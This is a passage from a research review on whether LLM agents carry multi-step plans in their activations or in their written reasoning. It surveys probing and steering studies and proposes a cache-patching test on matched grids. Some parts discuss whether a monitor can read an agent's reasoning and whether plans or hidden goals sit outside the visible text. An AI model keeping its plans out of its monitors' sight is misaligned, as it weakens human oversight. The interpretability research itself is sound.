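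This is the expected value of the best action given the belief, minus that of the action the model took. Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is in cell A and 30% that it is in cell B:

| Move | Value if in A | Value if in B | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 5 | 1 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 3.8 − 3.2 = 0.6. An agent with information about which cell it was in could choose the better move in each case, for an expected value of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.3. This is 1.5 more than the expected value of moving up. The researchers measure this loss from uncertainty separately so that they don't count it as the agent's error.

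Across all decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But the decoded beliefs became vaguer. On states that weren't in their training data, the probes decoded the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

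The measure depends heavily on the inferred values, which predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves on new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Guessing among four moves would give 25%. With values this inaccurate, even an agent that always followed its own preferences would seem to have a gap. The researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the second set fitted better.

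Three individual decisions give more direct evidence. In each, the model walked into a wall, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. It could work this out, though it may not have done so while choosing its move.

### When the choice settles during reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move through its written reasoning for 1,276 decisions. They stopped each trace at up to 80 points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its probabilities for the four moves. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed.

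The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the text stated a clear choice. The preferred move had settled before that statement in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens.

This lead is far longer in tokens than the eight or so in a couplet, but it covers only one move. It's also unclear whether the model holds the choice in its activations all that time. A forced answer may be a guess that the model makes only when asked, just as a person interrupted halfway through a sum can still estimate the total.

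"Commitment" also sounds too final. Preferences changed six times on average before settling, and even when the model gave a move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would later change. The experimenter can identify the last change only in hindsight. In 63% of decisions, the model wrote about a possible move before its preference settled, so the written reasoning may explain much of the final preference.

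### Text redirects the agent more easily than activations do

To test what the reasoning contributes, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. In 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt. The effect was about as strong with the first tenth of the reasoning as with nine-tenths of it.

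Adding a single sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct made the model switch to that move every time if its current favourite had a probability below 0.7. When the favourite had a probability of 0.95 or above, the model still switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations had much less effect. Over the last 12 or so reasoning tokens, a probe could predict how settled the model's choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations over these tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of pairs.

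This contrast supports only limited conclusions. The probe predicted how decided the model was, not which move it preferred, so its accuracy gave little reason to expect control over the move. The comparison is also uneven, because a transplanted trace replaces all the reasoning the model can attend to, while the activation edits left hundreds of earlier tokens in the cache. Finally, the researchers had no steering direction known to work in this model, so the 3.6% result doesn't rule out a representation of the move in the window.

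The text experiments are more informative. They show that much of what determines this agent's next move is in its written reasoning, which a person or monitor can read.

### Values that the agent doesn't act on

Okcu and colleagues inferred values from the agent's actions. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether a model's activations contain the right values even when it acts badly. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen2.5 7B and 32B.

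On the 5×5 grids, the agent could see only the four cells next to it, but each prompt listed everything it had seen so far. The models often moved in loops. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in only 12.6% of runs, and it went back and forth between the same two actions at least once in 81.2% of runs.

Each move's value was the negative of the number of steps that would remain after it, on the map known so far, with unseen cells counted as free. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the values of all four moves. The probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model. In at most 1.8% of decisions, the model chose the best move while the probe ranked another first. The probe identified the best move in over 95% of the decisions that the model got wrong.

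The other environment was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. A shop has no path lengths, so the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by running the model from that point 40 times and averaging the final rewards. They then used the probe to pick the better of two products. The probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, while the reverse was true in 8% to 13%.

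Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation. If they are right, the models evaluate where each option leads, which is part of planning, but fail to use the result to choose an action.

### Whose values does the probe read?

The probe may compute the values itself instead of reading them from the model. The researchers trained it on path lengths, and the activations contain the information it would need to estimate them, since other linear probes could read the status of each cell on the known map with 96% to 98% accuracy. If the probe does compute the values, the decisions where it is right and the model is wrong would only show that the probe is better at mazes than the model.

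A linear probe can't carry out a general search for the shortest path, which limits this objection. Luo and colleagues also compared the probe with Manhattan distance, the number of steps to the goal if there were no obstacles. In one position they print, the goal is three cells above the agent and the cell directly above it is blocked:

| Move | Steps left, ignoring obstacles | Steps left on the known map |
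| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 4 | 4 |
| Down | 4 | 6 |

Manhattan distance doesn't distinguish moving down from moving sideways. When the researchers used a probe to estimate the distance to the goal from every cell, its estimates were far more accurate than Manhattan distance where obstacles force a detour.

But this is a weak baseline, since it is wrong on those cells by definition. On such a small grid, a few simple rules might be enough, such as lowering the value of "down" whenever the cell below is blocked. It would be better to compare against the same linear probe trained on the map itself, written as a list of numbers for the agent's position, the goal and each known obstacle. Only an advantage over that probe would suggest that the model had computed something about the paths.

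A control by Okcu and colleagues points to the same problem. In a four-room grid, they fitted a value model to GPT-OSS-20B's activations twice. It predicted 45.4% of moves correctly when they trained it on the agent's own moves and 96.0% when they trained it on the best moves. They take this to mean that the activations contain a cleaner ranking of moves than the one the agent acts on. However, the agent's state determines the best move, so any activation that identifies the state can support a good prediction, even if the model never ranks the moves.

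The WebShop result is less open to this objection, because its values come from what the model went on to achieve and no simple formula gives them. But a product's similarity to the description was still a strong predictor of those values, so the model could represent how well a product matches without representing what would happen after clicking on it.

### Changing the activation as a real change in value would

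Luo and colleagues next tried to make the models act on these values. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had little effect on the choice, so they fitted a different edit, which they call natural value transport.

It starts from pairs of situations in which the options have different values. On the grid, two prompts are identical except that one cell is blocked in one and free in the other. For pair $i$, $\Delta v_i$ is the difference in the four values that the probe decodes, and $\Delta h_i$ is the difference in the activation. The method finds the matrix $B$ that best predicts the activation difference from the value difference:

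$$B = \arg\min_{B}\ \sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2$$

The weights $w_i$ balance the pairs, and the last term keeps $B$ small. To favour a move, the researchers choose a change in values $\delta v$ that makes that move look better than the alternative, and add $\alpha B\,\delta v$ to the activation. In WebShop, each pair is two products on the same page, and the value is a single number.

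A probe is fitted in the opposite direction, from activations to values, and this can produce a very different edit. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model's estimate of a value, $v$, is mixed with an unrelated quantity $n$:

$$h = (v + n,\ n)$$

The ideal probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives exactly $v$. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 is (0.5, −0.5). But when $v$ itself rises by 1, the activation changes by (1, 0), and this is the edit that the transport method would learn. The effect of each depends on what later layers use:

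| What later layers use | Effect of the probe edit | Effect of the transport edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first number | 0.5 | 1 |
| The sum of the two numbers | 0 | 1 |
| The first number minus the second | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the transport edit has the same effect as a real rise in value, but the probe edit does so only if later layers combine the numbers the same way the probe does. This probably also helps explain why differences of means tend to steer better than a classifier's weights.

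Transport edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently than probe edits, especially in later layers. Making the probe edit as large as the transport edit helped at some layers, but not consistently across tasks. Random directions of the same size and scrambled versions of the transport edit did not reproduce the effect.

However, the edit also includes everything that tends to change along with the value. Marking a cell as blocked changes the model's representation of that cell as well as the values of the moves. The edit might therefore work by making a move look blocked, in which case its success would be little evidence that the model compares values.

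### What happened when the edit ran during a task

Luo and colleagues then combined the two parts. At each decision, the probe identified the better option and the transport edit pushed the model towards it. The outcome is the success rate on the grid and the average reward in WebShop, where 1 is a perfect purchase:

| Task | Model | Episodes | Without steering | With steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
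| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.140 | 0.300 |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.580 | 0.640 |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.590 | 0.680 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 |

Every outcome improved, and the share of runs with loops fell in every case. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B on the grid is much larger than chance would explain. The other two grid gains are less certain, because with 100 maps the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points if the runs are treated as independent. Using the same maps with and without steering may make the comparison somewhat more precise.

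On the grid, if a move would hit a known obstacle or leave the board, the controller also replaced it with the valid move that the probe scored highest. If the unsteered runs lacked this rule, it could account for part of the improvement.

These gains show that the edits can improve real behaviour, which few of the experiments on agents have achieved. They don't show whether the model had evaluated its options. The direction of every edit came from a probe trained on correct path lengths or on the results of 40 trial runs, so a separate system trained on the same data could also have improved the agent's moves.

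*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probe weights to steer a model's internal beliefs in games and compared its choices with those it made when the beliefs were actually true. Changing a belief had only a weak influence on the model's action, possibly in part because the steering vectors were probe weights.

### Do agents choose greedily?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, which takes whatever looks best now and ignores where it leads. In their main test, agents answered questions by following links between facts in a knowledge graph. Every graph contained a path to the answer, so a failure meant the agent had chosen badly.

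They compared four ways of choosing the next link. The simplest took the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search kept the eight best partial paths. Lookahead simulated two steps from each option, and the team's own method, FLARE, simulated several possible futures and used their outcomes to revise the scores of the early steps. A trap is a first step that scores well immediately but leads to a poor outcome:

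| Measure | Highest immediate score | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered from first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap instead. The choice of first step therefore accounts for much of the difference between the methods.

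This is a good demonstration of how greedy choice can hurt performance, but the greediness is partly built into the method. The researchers defined the simplest method as taking the action with the highest immediate score, so it could not have looked ahead, whatever the model represented. Their proof that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad also allows scores that don't reflect an action's later consequences. If the score does reflect those consequences, choosing the highest-scoring action is a good way to plan. For example, on Luo and colleagues' grids, an agent that always took the move with the highest value would follow a shortest path on the known map.

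Results from ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act through text commands, are closer to ordinary use. An agent that alternated freely between reasoning and acting completed 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without added search. Explicit simulation helps an agent without this training, but the training can apparently provide most of that benefit.

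Arghal and colleagues saw greedy-looking behaviour when they hid parts of the grid. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps for no reason and walked towards known dead ends. The written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and rarely mentioned earlier moves. Giving GPT-OSS-20B more reasoning effort, or showing it its earlier reasoning, didn't help. The researchers attribute this to a lack of similar problems in training.

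Agents don't behave this way in every task. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that planned one tool call at a time with agents that planned the whole task and revised the plan only when necessary. On well-defined questions over data, the agents that planned the whole task were about as accurate and used far fewer tokens. So language models can write workable multi-step plans when the task is predictable, regardless of what their activations represent.

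### Steering a single decision

Some interventions on agents work much better than those on the grid. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user might write "Ship the Sam draft now" when there is only one draft for Sam, and the agent would still ask which draft to send. The study tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Given such requests, all five sometimes asked and sometimes acted.

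They trained a probe to predict, at the last prompt token, whether the model would ask a question, then shifted the activation there along the probe's direction. This turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into correct actions in test cases. Shifting along random directions changed at most one case in any model. The shift had to go well beyond the typical activation of a model about to act. Shifting only as far as that typical activation worked in 12% to 20% of cases in four of the models.

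In the same four models, a probe could also detect that the request was unambiguous, even when the model asked for clarification anyway. Changing that representation had no effect on the decision. This is stronger evidence than the grid result that a model can represent information without using it to decide, because a different edit at the same token succeeded, showing that the method can change the model's behaviour.

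This success doesn't extend to plans, because the edit acts at the moment of choice between two options and the choice takes effect in the next few tokens. A result in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) has the same limitation. Probes predicted from the prompt whether a model would need a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. The label was whether the model failed without the tool, so the probes may have been detecting hard questions.

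Other work steers agents over whole tasks. *REVEAL* (2026) describes methods that derive steering directions from successful and failed trajectories, or that correct an agent's drift when it moves from reasoning to action. These directions might make an agent more reliable without revealing what it intends to do, since successful and failed trajectories can differ in many ways besides the plan.

### A strategy that doesn't fit the page

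In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a plan. They examined 2,071 actions by Qwen2.5-7B as a web agent on live websites. The prompt listed the possible actions on each page, but 32.6% of the actions the model wrote were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't include.

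Many of these errors involved elements with names such as "Search" or "Explore". The researchers suggest that the model had committed to a strategy, such as searching first, that the page didn't support. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions, but it lost much of its effect when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently.

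A correction here means only that the model chose something on the list. It doesn't show that the model had a strategy or that steering replaced that strategy with another.

Aghzal and colleagues found it hard to go further with patching. Patching the best combination of attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Corrupting the list of actions often failed to change a valid choice. In about half of those cases, the agent had used the same element before and could copy it from its written history. They also tried to create matched prompts by removing the valid action that the model had chosen, but this led to an invented action in only 38% of cases. Once the two runs had taken different actions, they were on different pages, so their next steps could not be compared fairly.

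## Designing a test for long-horizon planning

A test for long plans needs two tasks that require the same actions at first and different ones later, so that the two runs stay comparable. An experimenter can then change the agent's activations at the first step, check that the next few actions stay the same, and see whether a later action changes. The test proposed below combines parts of published experiments, but nobody seems to have run it as a whole.

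### Where an agent could keep a plan

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor and, on its fourth move, turns up towards a key. The information behind that turn could have reached it in three ways:

- Written text: before its first move, the agent wrote "turn up at the junction", and it attends to those words later.
- Cached keys and values: the agent worked out the turn before its first move without writing it down, and attention heads read the result from the cache at the fourth.
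- Fresh recomputation: the agent kept nothing and works out the turn from the map when it gets there.

An experimenter can't tell from an agent's behavior alone whether it is using a cached route or recomputing it. The model computes every key and value from the text, so two ordinary runs with the same text have the same cache. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to insert cache entries that the text would not have produced.

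| Source of the turn | Intervention | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written text | Replace what the agent wrote with text from a run that turns the other way | The turn changes |
| Cached keys and values | Replace the entries from the first step and leave the text alone | The turn changes |
| Fresh recomputation | Replace activations at the current step | The turn changes, although replacing earlier text or cache entries had no effect |

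The agent also needs a way to keep information between moves. In the grid experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the agent is prompted anew at each step without its history, so it can't carry a plan in its activations from one move to the next. Those experiments therefore don't test whether the model would carry a plan if it could.

The proposed test requires the whole episode to stay in one context. The software also must not delete earlier reasoning between moves, because the model would then recompute the keys and values of the remaining text without that reasoning.

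### Changing the cache while the text stays the same

Two studies have separated cached information from text, though not in agents. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave large open models questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by a row of meaningless dots. With 100 or more dots, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions rose from 54% to about 72%.

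They then took 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the keys and values at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. The dots were the same in both runs, so any effect had to come from the copied keys and values. The first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. The proposed test should therefore record the probability of each move as well as the move itself.

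In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) studied models trained to reason through a few hidden steps instead of written ones. In their example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 5 red balls and 13 in total. A matched problem leaves 11 red balls. If the cache entries copied from the matched problem contain the 11, the model should add it to Alice's 8 blue balls and answer 19.

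In a small GPT-2 model, copying only the values from the hidden steps made the new answer the top choice among the candidates nearly every time. Copying only the keys had much less effect. In several models with 8 billion weights, the cache entries that changed the answer were those for the prompt. An agent that worked like these larger models would be rereading the map in its prompt. The experimenter should therefore patch each part of the cache separately and treat a change to the map's entries as an edit to the prompt.

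### Two grids that differ at the fourth move

In the grids below, X is a wall, A the agent, K the key, D a locked door and G the goal. The left one is the "up" grid and the right one the "down" grid:

```
X X X X X X X X X      X X X X X X X X X
X X X X K X X X X      X X X X . X X X X
X X X X . X X X X      X X X X . X X X X
X A . . . D . G X      X A . . . D . G X
X X X X . X X X X      X X X X . X X X X
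X X X X . X X X X      X X X X K X X X X
X X X X X X X X X      X X X X X X X X X
```

Both routes take ten moves and begin with three moves to the right. The agent then has to go up two cells and back in one grid, and down two cells and back in the other. After that, both routes go to the right again, through the door. A change made before the first move would therefore show up three moves later, and each extra cell of corridor would lengthen the horizon by one move.

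The agent sees the map only in the first prompt. After every move, the environment returns the same short message. If the agent writes only its moves, the text of the two runs is identical from the end of the map to the fourth move. Arghal and colleagues wrote their grids so that every cell was one token. Doing the same here would also make the token positions in the two prompts line up.

Giving both grids the same first moves makes it easier to interpret what a probe finds. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from Gemma 2's activations. The maps relied more on features that helped with the next token than on features the model had prepared for later positions. This fits the "breadcrumbs" account in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, in which features that help with the next token also help with later ones. In the two grids,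 the difference between up and down doesn't help the model choose the first move, so a representation of that difference can't be a by-product of choosing between right and another move.

The activation could still be part of a general map, because in this pair a representation of "key above" looks the same as one of "turn up". Half of the pairs should therefore keep the key in one place, at the far side of a loop, and use a wall to block either the upper or the lower route. If patching works equally well on these pairs, the activation holds more than the key's location.

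### The delayed-effect test

With reasoning switched off, the procedure would be:

1. Run the agent on both grids several times without changing anything. Keep layouts where it usually makes the correct turn in each.
2. Train a linear probe on activations from the tokens between the map and the first move to predict the fourth move. Compare it with the same kind of probe trained on the map written as numbers, and test both on new layouts.
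3. Run the "up" grid again. At the tokens between the map and the first move, replace the activations with those from the "down" grid. Leave the map's own tokens alone.
4. Let the agent continue. Keep only the runs in which the first three moves are still to the right.
5. At the fourth move, record the probabilities of "up" and "down" as well as the move itself.
6. Repeat with the first three moves and all the messages written in by the experimenter, so that the text can't change.
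7. Repeat in the other direction, from the "up" grid into the "down" grid.

The probe could be computing the turn from a copy of the map in the model's activations, even if the model hasn't planned the turn itself. The probe is therefore mainly useful for choosing which layers and positions to patch.

Keeping only runs with unchanged first moves can bias the results. If the patch often disrupts the first move, the remaining runs may be the ones where it had little effect on anything. The experimenter should report how many runs were excluded. Supplying the first three moves avoids the problem because no runs need to be excluded.

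Steering could replace the patch in step 3. The steering vector would be the average difference in activations between the "down" and "up" grids over many layouts, and it would be added once, before the first move.

### Separating text from activations when the agent reasons

If the agent writes out its reasoning, the patch can affect the fourth move by changing what the agent writes. The experimenter then needs four conditions. Let $P(c,w)$ be the probability of turning down, where $c$ is 1 if the first step's activations are patched and $w$ is 1 if the text written before the turn comes from the patched run. The total effect splits into two parts:

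$$P(1,1)-P(0,0) = \big[P(1,0)-P(0,0)\big] + \big[P(1,1)-P(1,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect with the original text held fixed, which only activations can carry. The second is the additional effect of changing the text. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Text from the original run | Text from the patched run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original activations | 4% | 60% |
| Patched activations | 6% | 63% |

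The patch raises the probability by 59 percentage points in total, but by only 2 points when the text stays the same, so this agent would be storing its plan almost entirely in the text it writes.

The original text may make the test too hard because it might include the words "I need to go up at the junction". Okcu and colleagues found that transplanted reasoning strongly influenced the next move, and it could easily override a weaker signal in the cache. A fairer version would replace the reasoning with the same number of dots in both runs. Some models can produce such filler themselves. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts.

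One can also copy an activation into another run without copying the text around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* ran a model on the same question twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. It then copied one activation from the written reasoning to the last prompt token of the answer-only run. In the grid test, one would copy an activation from the end of a written plan for the "down" grid into a run on the "up" grid where the model has to move without writing a plan.

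*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) applied this kind of patching to school-level maths problems and found that single activations could carry information needed for the solution even when the written reasoning ended in a wrong answer.

### When the map contradicts the patch

After the patch, the map still shows the key above the corridor. If the agent checks a stored route against the map before turning, the patch would fail even though the agent had a plan. Two variations make the test more sensitive.

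In one version of the test, the base grid has a key in each arm, and either key opens the door. Each source grid has only one key. The two routes in the base grid are equally good, so a stored preference for one of them doesn't conflict with anything in that grid.

In a second test, the experimenter leaves the activations unpatched but blocks attention to the map from every position after the first move. If the agent still turns the right way, it must have stored what it needed in the tokens between the map and the first move. If it starts guessing, it may just cope badly with blocked attention. To check this, the experimenter can add a written note such as "turn up at the junction" and keep the map blocked. If the agent follows the note, it can still act on information it has.

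Patching the current step helps locate the source of the turn. At the fourth move, the experimenter replaces the activation at the last token before the agent's answer, one layer at a time. The patch should start to change the agent's move at the layer where information about the turn reaches that token. To find out where the information came from, the experimenter can block attention from that token to the map, and then to the tokens from the first step.

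### Testing whether earlier steps prepare for later ones

The test so far can provide evidence only of forward planning, because the moves before the turn are the same whatever the target. To look for backward planning, the experimenter could put a red key in the upper arm, a blue key in the lower arm, and, further along, a red door and a blue door that both lead to the goal. In the source grids, a wall blocks one of the doors.

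The experimenter could patch in activations from a grid where only the blue door is open. If the agent then fetches the blue key and later uses the blue door, an earlier step has changed to suit a later one. But the patch may have transferred only the instruction to fetch the blue key, and an agent holding that key would choose the blue door anyway. To test for this, the experimenter could repeat the patched run but give the agent both keys at the junction. If the agent still prefers the blue door, the patched activations also influenced its choice of door.

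### Controls and the number of grids

Three quick checks can test the patching setup. Patching a run with its own activations should change nothing, and neither should patching in activations from a different layout with the same turn. Patching in an activation from a grid whose route starts with "up" should change the first move, which would confirm that the patch can affect behaviour.

The test also needs a positive control, because none of these checks shows that it would detect a stored route. As with couplets, the experimenter could train a copy of the model to store a plan, here by fine-tuning it while blocking attention to the map after the first move. Patching activations at the tokens between the map and the first move should then change the copy's route. The path-finding models in *Internal Planning in Language Models* are less suitable as a control, because nobody has shown that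 they use the information about later nodes in their early activations.

Ding and colleagues fixed their decision rules in advance, and similar rules would suit the grids. They interpreted a result only if the model solved at least 80% of the unpatched problems. They identified a stretch of the cache as the carrier only if patching it produced the expected answer at least 80% of the time and patching the main alternative did so at most 25% of the time. They called it necessary only if corrupting it lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. When the checks failed, they made no claim about the mechanism.

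Detecting a smaller effect takes more grids. With five pairs of couplets, Ma and Rui got an interval 30 points wide. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so a 10-point interval would take about 45 pairs.

A delayed effect may be much smaller. Suppose the agent makes the wrong turn in 5% of unpatched runs and 15% of patched ones. With one run of each kind on $n$ layouts, and treating the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

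$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95 + 0.15\times0.85}{n}}$$

The standard error is 4.2 percentage points with 100 layouts and 3.0 with 200. The chance of detecting the 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level is about 67% with 100 layouts and 92% with 200, so 200 test layouts would be a reasonable minimum, with a separate set for choosing the layers and positions. Rotated copies of a layout and repeated runs on it should count as one observation.

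### Results that would count against a stored plan

A negative result is convincing only if the agent solves the task and the patch redirects the fine-tuned copy. The experimenter could then conclude that the original model doesn't carry a substantial plan in its activations over this horizon if two more conditions hold. First, with the text held fixed, the 95% interval for the patch's effect lies entirely below 10 points, including on the grids with two keys. Second, with the map blocked, the agent turns correctly no more often than chance without a written note, but does so reliably with one.

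If there were no real effect, an interval based on 200 layouts would typically extend about 4 points either side of zero, so the test could meet this standard. Meeting it would not rule out look-ahead that starts over at every step, as in the chess network Leela.

The table gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results would support:

| Result | Strongest claim |
| --- | --- |
| The agent often fails the task, or the patch doesn't redirect the fine-tuned copy | None |
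| The probe beats the map baseline, but early patches and swapped text don't change the turn | The route is unusually easy to read from the activations |
| Only changes to the map or the current step affect the turn | The agent recomputes its route, possibly with some look-ahead |
| Swapping the text changes the turn, but patching the cache with the text fixed does not | The agent carries its plan in writing |
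| The patch changes the turn only when the agent can write freely | Early activations affect the later move through the text |
| The patch changes the turn with the text fixed and the first three moves unchanged | Forward planning in activations, three actions ahead |
| The patch also changes which key the agent fetches, and the choice of door changes even when it holds both keys | Forward and backward planning in activations |

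Even the last row would fall short of showing that the agent had compared the routes or would revise its plan after a surprise.

### Extending the test to code and research

A coding task can have the same structure as the grids. Suppose two versions of a repository have notes that differ in one line, which determines whether a bug should be fixed in the parser or in the settings file. In both versions, the sensible first steps are to run the tests and open the log. The experimenter replays recorded outputs for these steps, so apart from that line, the agent sees the same text in both runs until it makes its first edit. Its choice of which file to edit corresponds to the fourth move in the grids.

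Many decisions have no such marker. An agent might decide to write a new test before fixing the bug, or to run a small pilot before a full experiment, and it could word either decision in many ways. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in the activations that represents the decision, instead of from an output token. They suggest this for questions such as why a model refused a request, and for cases where a hidden goal affects behaviour without producing one telltale word. They note that little earlier work has done this.

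An ordinary attribution graph starts from the score of a token, which is the dot product of the final activation and a vector for that token. To study a decision, the experimenter can replace the token's vector with a vector $d$ for the decision. To find $d$, the experimenter could record activations just before the agent's first command, average them over runs that wrote a test first, and subtract the average over runs that fixed the bug immediately. Attribution patching can then use $d^\top h_{\ell,t}$ as its score, where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and estimate how much each earlier activation contributes to that score.

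If the largest contributions come from a sentence where the agent wrote that it would add a test, the plan is probably in the text. If they come from the user's instructions, the agent may be rereading them. Early tokens that contribute heavily but come from text with no mention of tests would be better candidates for where a plan is stored. Patching the activations at those tokens while keeping the text fixed would test this.

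The method depends on the quality of $d$, so before tracing anything, the experimenter should check that adding $d$ changes the decision, even when the prompt looks different. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tested steering on web agents in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*. The share of invented actions that steering corrected fell from 85% to 58% when the same actions appeared as a numbered list.

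### Whether trajectories need new methods

Aghzal and colleagues argue that current interpretability methods are not enough to explain what agents do over many steps. They distinguish surface errors, such as a missing bracket in a command, from errors that develop over a trajectory. In one example, an agent is supposed to get a footballer's World Cup statistics from ESPN's website, but it searches Google and ends up on Wikipedia. Each action is well formed, but the agent is following the wrong plan.

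They say that such errors violate three assumptions behind the usual methods. The first is that a few components and positions account for the behaviour. The second is that the experimenter has a stable baseline for comparison, but an agent's context grows after every action. The third is that everything relevant happens inside the model, but a website can change between two identical runs. They add that the step where an error appears may come long after the step that caused it, so an experimenter could easily analyse the wrong one.

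The grid test avoids some of these problems. Matched maps and fixed messages give it a stable baseline, and replaying outputs keeps the outside world from changing. The test also looks for a delay between cause and effect instead of assuming there is none. But it handles distributed computation only by patching many tokens and layers together, which can detect a stored plan but doesn't show how the model uses it. If the agent spreads a plan over hundreds of tokens of its own notes, patching the first step may miss it.

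Replay stops working if the patched agent runs a command that the original agent didn't, because there is no recorded output to return. The experimenter then has to restore a saved copy of the environment and let the runs diverge. From that point, an early activation can affect a later decision by changing a file or a web page, and a gradient computed inside the model doesn't capture that effect.

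Aghzal and colleagues anticipate the objection that existing methods will work if researchers use them more carefully. They accept that these methods give partial insights but doubt that they can produce full, usable explanations. Their web-agent results support this doubt for live websites but are weaker evidence about agents in general because, as they acknowledge, the results come from one model with 7 billion weights and one kind of error. Detecting a plan is also a more modest aim than explaining a failure, and existing methods may be enough for it in environments that an experimenter can reset.

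In a follow-up on the same agent, Aghzal and colleagues call for benchmarks in which researchers know both the failure and what triggered it. A model fine-tuned to store a route would be a small step toward such a benchmark. They also recommend training sparse autoencoders on agents' trajectories, because the features of an autoencoder trained on ordinary text mostly promoted words unrelated to the agent's errors.

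### What outsiders can test on closed models

Most outside researchers can only send text to a closed model and read its output. But they can still replace its notes or its history and see whether its actions change. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for the plans, memories and constraints that agents write down. An agent passes if its action changes when the decisive information changes, but not when irrelevant details change. The paper does not claim that the written record reveals the model's internal mechanism.

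A text-only test can't distinguish a cached route from a recomputed one. If an outsider deleted the map after the first move, the model would process the remaining text without it, and any route stored in the cache would be lost too. A failure at the junction therefore wouldn't show whether the model had stored a route. The full test requires access to the activations, so in practice the developer has to run it or give someone else access.

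Feeding a closed model's transcripts to an open model can't show what the closed model represented when it chose its actions, because the recorded activations belong to the open model. *REVEAL* recorded the activations of three open models as they processed GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, and made steering vectors from the differences in activations between successful and failed attempts. With steering, Qwen3.6-27B completed 35 of 89 tasks instead of 30, and GPT-OSS-20B completed 9 instead of 3. The gain for Qwen could easily be chance, although all three models improved.
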